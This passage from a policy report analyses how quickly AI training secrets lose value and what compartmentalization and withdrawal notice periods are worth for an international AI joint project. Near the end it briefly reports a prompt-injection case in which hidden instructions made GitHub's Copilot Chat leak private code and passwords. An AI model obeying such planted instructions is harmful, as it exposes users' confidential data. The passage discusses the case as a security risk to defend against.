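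AI may shorten the time a trade secret stays legally protected. American law does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means, and in Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) several lawyers expect AI to put more information in that category. One of them says that if a person coding in a basement with Claude could work the information out, that would suggest it was never much of a secret. The lawyer contrasts this person with a team of scientists using a specially adapted model. If AI agents keep getting better at rediscovering training methods, companies may find it harder to persuade a judge that those methods deserve protection.

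### Judges and the early internet

During the internet boom of the 1990s, American judges had to decide how fast technical knowledge goes out of date. In *DoubleClick v. Henderson* (1997), two executives at an internet advertising company had planned a rival business using its confidential information, and the company asked a New York court to bar them from competing with it for a year. The court barred them for six months, reasoning that internet advertising was changing so fast that their knowledge would lose most of its value within a year.

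Two years later, in *EarthWeb v. Schlack*, a federal judge in New York refused to enforce a one-year non-compete against an executive who had managed the content of EarthWeb's websites. The judge wrote that, for someone in that industry, a year away from work was "several generations, if not an eternity".

These rulings seem to support the argument that know-how goes out of date quickly, but the two men in the DoubleClick case and the one in the EarthWeb case were executives, and much of what they knew concerned customers, prices and plans. A price list can go out of date in a quarter, much sooner than a good method, which may last for years. The EarthWeb judge also had other objections to the clause, including doubts about whether it covered the new job.

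A court reached a different result when the knowledge was more technical. In 2008 IBM sued to stop Mark Papermaster, an expert on its Power processors, from joining Apple. His non-compete lasted a year, like the one in the EarthWeb case, but this time a judge in the same federal court barred him from starting work. IBM and Apple then settled, and he started at Apple about six months after leaving IBM.

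In trade-secret cases, judges often try to estimate how long an honest competitor would have needed to develop the same thing, which is closer to what a joint project would need to know. They then bar the defendant from using the secret for about that long. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, allows an injunction to continue after a secret becomes public, until the advantage gained by misusing it has gone. That advantage is the head start defined earlier, measured in time instead of efficiency.

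The length of court injunctions varies with the technology. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), former employees of the company now called 3M had used its secrets to build a precision tape recorder. 3M asked for a permanent injunction, while the former employees' company opposed any injunction. The appeals court approved two years, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to build such a machine after the secrets became public. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the same court upheld an eight-month injunction over a blade that cut potatoes into spirals.

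No one has published this calculation for a frontier training method. A judge who tried it would need to know how soon other laboratories would have found the method, and those laboratories would be reluctant to say. A court could also do little about a government that had left a joint project, because that government could ignore the injunction.

### How soon industrial secrets reached rivals

Court cases involve secrets that someone thought were worth fighting over. The economist Edwin Mansfield got a more typical picture by asking 100 American companies how quickly information about their technology reached competitors. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process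 worked within about a year of its development. Information about manufacturing processes spread somewhat more slowly than information about products, which competitors can buy and take apart.

The channels were much the same as in AI today. Engineers changed jobs and talked to friends at other companies, suppliers and customers passed information on, and competitors read patents. Training methods are more like manufacturing processes than products, because a customer who uses a model can't see how its developer trained it.

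A one-year lag is longer than most gaps between AI models. If a joint project's methods took that long to reach outsiders, a departing member would leave with a threefold to tenfold head start. But the companies in Mansfield's study could report only the leaks they knew about, so the true lag may have been shorter.

A rival that obtains the information also needs time to put it to use. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators needed on average about 70 per cent of the time and 65 per cent of the money the original developer had spent. At that rate, an imitator that learned the details of a three-year project would still have had about two years of work to do. Staff who had already done the work could presumably repeat it faster than an imitator could.

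### Who gains from a long or a short estimate

The estimates run from 2.5 months to several years, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the period describes | Duration | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck and Anders | How far ahead an employee's knowledge is | 2.5 months | Counts only what is useful for safety |
| Dean | China's lag behind the best American models | about 6 months | A forecast about models, not methods |
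| Situational Awareness | Secrets needed for a 10- to 100-fold advantage | 2 to 4 years | Assumes that nothing leaks |
| DeepMind's embargo | Delay before publishing sensitive papers | 6 months | Starts late; researchers want to publish |
| DeepMind's non-competes | Time before staff can join a rival | 6 to 12 months | Also keeps talent from rivals; limited by law |
| xAI | Engineering effort a rival could save | "years" | A plaintiff's claim |
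| *DoubleClick* | Ban on competing | 6 months | Mostly commercial knowledge |
| *EarthWeb* | Non-compete the judge refused to enforce as too long | 1 year | Mostly commercial knowledge |
| *Lamb-Weston* and *Winston* | Injunctions to remove a head start | 8 months and 2 years | Slower-moving technologies |
| Mansfield | Time for technical details to reach rivals | about 1 year | Companies see only some leaks |

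The longest estimates for AI come from Aschenbrenner, who wanted much stricter security, and xAI, which wanted a court to act against a former engineer. Amodei, who wanted government help, put a price on secrets but didn't say how long they last. They may all be sincere, but none of them would have gained by calling the secrets short-lived.

A short estimate suits companies that are hiring, people changing jobs, and outside researchers, who would like to believe they can do good work without joining a company. Buck concludes from the 2.5-month figure that outsiders currently know enough to make reasonable decisions.

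Some companies have been on both sides of these disputes. xAI began with researchers from four competitors and later sued one of those companies over its hiring. When xAI sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that it had hired people in the ordinary way. Four months after winning, it accused Apple of benefiting from OpenAI's confidential files.

The participants in a joint project would have similar conflicts of interest. Its security officials would be blamed for a leak but not for slow research, so they would tend to assume that secrets last. Its scientists would want to talk freely, so they would tend to assume the opposite. A government quietly thinking of leaving would gain the most by persuading the others that everything its staff knew would soon be worthless.

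## What compartmentalization is worth once aging is counted

A joint project would have to set its security rules before anyone knew how long its secrets would last, and many of its advisers would have a stake in the answer. It could still work out how much delay would be justified if the secrets lasted a given time, and look for protections that slow the work less.

### What 20 experts agreed on

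In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how to protect algorithmic insights. Ten met in San Francisco and ten contributed separately. The experts strongly agreed that protecting these insights requires sophisticated compartmentalization, but disagreed on how far to take it. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that tight security would reduce productivity. They differed on whether the protection was worth that loss.

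Most of the participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better able to judge what the measures would prevent than how much they would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the slowdown and leave each organization to judge it.

They do describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. The first should stop an amateur with $1,000, and the fifth a state that puts 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into one operation. The experience of Dr. Chen, the fictional researcher who asks about another team's recipe, gives an idea of the cost:

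- At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary.
- At level 3, a researcher from the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer.
- At level 4, two authorized people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her building on removable media.

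Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to be a minimal burden and level 3 a noticeable one. Levels 4 and 5 would change people's personal lives as well as their work. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. Level 5 bans remote work and may require staff to live on site.

Level 5 also restricts certain insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. An international project could not follow that rule for any insight it wanted scientists from several member countries to work on. It would therefore realistically have to choose a lower level, unless it were willing to shut most members out of its most important research.

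### How much delay is worth accepting

The break-even calculation below is this report's own, not a published estimate. If compartmentalization slows the project's research by a fraction s for T years, the project ends up s × T years behind where it would have been.

Suppose also that a member leaves with probability p, and that outsiders learn the project's methods L years late, as in the earlier head-start model. In an open project, the departing member would take home L years of progress that outsiders lack. Compartments hold back a share c of this, so on average they prevent a loss of p × c × L years. Finally, let w be how much worse it is for the project when a rival gains a year than when the project itself loses one. Compartments are worth having when

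s < w × p × c × L / T

The speed of progress does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel when measured in logarithms. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the departing member takes more with it, but each month of delay also sets the project back further.

The table assumes that w is 1, that the member has a 30 per cent chance of leaving within three years, and that compartments hold back half of the head start.

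| Outsiders' lag (L) | Largest slowdown worth accepting | Total delay over three years | Largest slowdown, counting duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7% | 18 days | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 27 days | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 5% | 55 days | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 10% | 110 days | 6.7% |

The second column compares the member's head start on the day it leaves with the project's delay after three years. The last column also accounts for how long each lasts. The head start shrinks to nothing over L years, while the project's delay builds up over T years, so the limit becomes w × p × c × (L/T)². This version is much less favorable to compartments when the lag is short. It still errs in their favor, because it ignores that the project would remain behind after the three years.

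With the recent gaps of three to eight months between released models, the simpler limit would be between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent. The informal need-to-know rules of level 2 might well stay below that limit, but level 4 seems very unlikely to.

The right value of w depends on who leaves. If the project mainly cares about its lead over its nearest rival, w is about 1 for a departing member with enough chips to become that rival, because a month's head start for that member shortens the lead as much as a month of delay does. It is lower for a country with few chips, and higher for one that the other members expect to use AI against them. If w were 5, the limit for a six-month lag would rise from 2.5 to 12.5 per cent.

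Compartments also protect against spies, hackers and researchers who change jobs, and a project should count those benefits too. But if tighter security makes outsiders wait longer for the project's methods, any member that leaves has a bigger head start over them.

Compartments might also make members more likely to leave, since a country whose scientists see little of the research has less reason to stay. Suppose the chance of departure is 20 per cent in an open project and 30 per cent in a compartmentalized one. With a six-month lag, the limit is then 0.8 per cent, half what it would be with a 20 per cent chance in both. If compartments doubled the chance of departure to 40 per cent, holding back half the knowledge would achieve nothing.

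### When a whole national team leaves

Assuming that compartmentalization holds back half of the head start may also be optimistic. Buck and Anders guessed that a technical employee knows more than half of what a chief executive knows that outsiders don't, and their guess already allowed for some compartmentalization.

Compartmentalization also protects less well against a departing country than against a spy. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, one advantage of level 5 is that an attacker must recruit or coerce someone in each compartment. But a government leaving a joint project can call all its scientists home and ask them to pool what they know.

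Suppose the project's secrets are spread evenly over ten compartments, and each scientist works in one, chosen at random. Five departing scientists would take home 41 per cent of the secrets on average, so compartments would hold back 59 per cent. Twenty scientists would take home 88 per cent, leaving 12 per cent. The limit for a six-month lag would then fall from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent.

The project could prevent this by keeping each country's scientists together in a few compartments. If the 20 scientists worked in only three of the ten, they could take home no more than 30 per cent. Los Alamos did something similar when it kept its British visitors out of the plutonium work. But the project could no longer put scientists where they would be most useful. And if only one country's team understood some part of the work, their departure would do more damage.

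### Letting knowledge age before a member leaves

A notice period is a form of protection that disrupts research only when a member leaves, while compartments slow it every day. The project closes the member's access on the day it announces that it will leave, and by the time the member is free to build its own models, its knowledge is out of date.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with the 90 days required by the Chemical Weapons Convention and the year required by the Outer Space Treaty. (Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task.) *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70 per cent of a sample of 86 international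 agreements.

Both proposals are for agreements to restrict AI development, and neither uses the notice period to let knowledge age. Scher and colleagues want the departing country to have time to show that it can't build dangerous AI and to hand over or disable its AI chips. Finke wants members to be able to respond quickly if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period might fall behind.

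A joint project could use the same kind of clause. The table shows the share of a head start, measured in logarithms, that would remain on the day of exit if access ended on the day of notice.

| Notice period | Outsiders lag by 4 months | by 6 months | by 1 year | by 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% | about 88% |
| 4 months | none | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 12 months | none | none | none | 50% |

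A year's notice would use up any head start of a year or less. With a two-year head start and threefold progress a year, the member would be nine times as efficient as outsiders when it gave notice and three times as efficient when it left. The remaining advantage would also last only half as long, so its total value would be a quarter of the original.

In the break-even formula, the notice period is subtracted from the lag, L. A year's notice would reduce the limit for a two-year lag from 10 to 5 per cent. For lags of up to a year the limit would fall to zero, so compartments would add nothing against a member that gave the required notice before leaving.

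The clause would work only if the departing country remained bound by the project's ban on outside frontier training until the end of the one-year notice period. Otherwise its scientists could go home and begin training models the next week, while their knowledge was still fresh. Even if the ban held, the country's government could collect as much information as possible before giving notice.

A government might also leave without giving notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal rules are hard to enforce, and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They suggest ways to keep control of a departing country's chips, including remote kill switches, chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running, and data centers in third countries.

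Control over chips would give a joint project a second way to make the knowledge go out of date. According to the figures Finke cites, a country that had to replace its data centers would need at least four months, or about a year for a very large data center, even if it already had the chips. A four-month head start would be gone before the country could begin a large training run, whether or not it had given notice.

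### When secrets would last for years

Those calculations suggest that, if outsiders are only a few months behind, a joint project should mostly rely on light compartments and a notice period. It would need more protection if outsiders fell years behind, which could happen if the project pulled far ahead or if an agreement stopped other people's research.

Forethought would like the project to be far ahead, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. A closed monopoly would also give outsiders less to study and copy, so methods would reach them more slowly. Forethought lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more countries.

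A departing member could take home only part of such a lead. Suppose the project had 30 times the effective computing power of its nearest rival, a factor of ten from chips and a factor of three from better methods. The member's scientists would know the methods, but the project would keep the chips.

A young project would also have little to lose. After one year it could have only a year's worth of secrets, plus whatever its companies had brought in, even if secrets spread very slowly. If it began with no secrets and outsiders then made no progress, L would be three years at the end of the third year, and the limit would be 15 per cent. A project could therefore start with light compartments and tighten them as its lead grew.

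Restrictions on outside research would have a stronger effect. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and forbid countries from funding, teaching or publishing it. They think this is necessary because inspectors can find only large clusters of chips. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the clusters inspectors needed to find would shrink by two-thirds each year.

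Their agreement would stop frontier development everywhere, so there would be no joint project to leave. But if a joint project carried on alone while everyone else obeyed the ban, outsiders would not rediscover its methods or develop better ones, so a departing member's head start would last as long as the ban did.

The head start would also help the member get around limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A member with methods three times as efficient as the public ones could stay within that limit and still train a model that would take anyone else 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, and a secret that large would make the limit nearly meaningless for the member that held it.

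### Research done by AI

AI is taking over more of AI research, which could shorten or extend how long secrets last. The evidence on how much this has changed AI research so far is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

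Both statements could be true, because AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace, for instance if each improvement takes more effort than the last. Kavukcuoglu also had more reason to emphasize fast progress in an interview than his colleagues had in a safety report. Anthropic may be further along, if Cotra is right that its progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much.

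For a joint project, the most important factor is who has the best AI models that do research. If outsiders can buy or download them, they will rediscover the project's methods and find better ones sooner, so both kinds of aging speed up. For example, anyone could pay to use the model that did best in Prime Intellect's test.

The effect is the opposite if the project keeps its best AI to itself. Suppose outside methods keep improving threefold a year while the project's improve ninefold, and the two start level. If none of the project's methods leak, after three years it will be 27 times as efficient as outsiders, who will need another three years to reach that level. A member that leaves at that point takes a 27-fold lead with it. The project needs a year and a half to make that much progress, so by the break-even formula compartmentalization is worth a slowdown of up to 7.5 per cent.

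Buck and Anders think competition will shrink employees' information advantage in the near term. They think the advantage could grow again later if one company's AI sped up its research so much that the company no longer feared its rivals. Gossip might then stop too.

A joint project would probably begin closer to that later stage. Forethought considers such a project more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI will soon accelerate its own development. As an example of what they might expect, it mentions methods improving 100,000-fold in a year. At that speed, even a four-month lag would give a departing member a 46-fold head start. The speed cancels out of the break-even formula, so it doesn't change the result. But a government would surely care about a head start that large, because it could bring a dangerous capability within reach of a country with quite a small cluster.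 The government could reflect that concern by choosing a higher value of w.

AI agents could also reduce how much compartments slow research. If agents ran most of the experiments, they could use findings from every compartment while each human team saw only its own, and departing scientists would know much less.

People could get around this arrangement by asking the agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access to all of an organization's code can reveal secrets to employees who are not supposed to see them. In 2025, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, an AI coding assistant, leak code and passwords from private projects. Giving each compartment its own agent would be safer, but the agents would face the same barriers as the people.

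### Guarding only the insights that last

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter compartments for techniques that go out of date unusually slowly. This fits the experimental evidence that only a few ideas last for years.

The potential savings are large. Suppose compartments around one line of research slow the whole project by 1 per cent. Suppose also that this research produces an insight with a threefold efficiency gain, which outsiders will not match before the member leaves. If methods otherwise improve threefold a year, the insight is worth a year of progress. With the earlier values for the other terms, it justifies a slowdown of 5 per cent over three years. (Here the speed of progress does matter, because the insight has a fixed size. At tenfold a year it would justify only 2.4 per cent.)

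The project could therefore guard five lines of research at the slower rate of progress, and still break even if just one of them produced such an insight. But it would have to choose them much better than at random. METR's researcher recognized the one breakthrough in the NanoGPT speedrun only in hindsight, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also doubt that organizations can rely on protecting a few obvious insights.

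Another possibility is to keep every new idea secret until someone has assessed it. Scher and colleagues point out that American law has treated nuclear weapons information this way since 1946, restricting it from the moment anyone creates it unless the government decides otherwise. A joint project could keep each new method within the team that found it for a month, test it in models of several sizes, and then share it unless its benefit grew quickly with scale.

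If every method came into general use a month late, the project would be delayed by about a month. Guarding the important insight would add another 11 days over three years, for a total of about 41. The expected benefit is 55 days, so the tests would have to identify the insight about three times in four for the benefit to match the delay. They would have to identify it more often if ideas built on one another, because each idea would be held back a month before other teams could use it to develop the next.

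The wait would do less harm if the project applied it only to the kinds of ideas that have lasted in the past, such as new architectures and rules for scaling up training. The project would then share data filters and chip-specific code without delay with all the teams that needed them.
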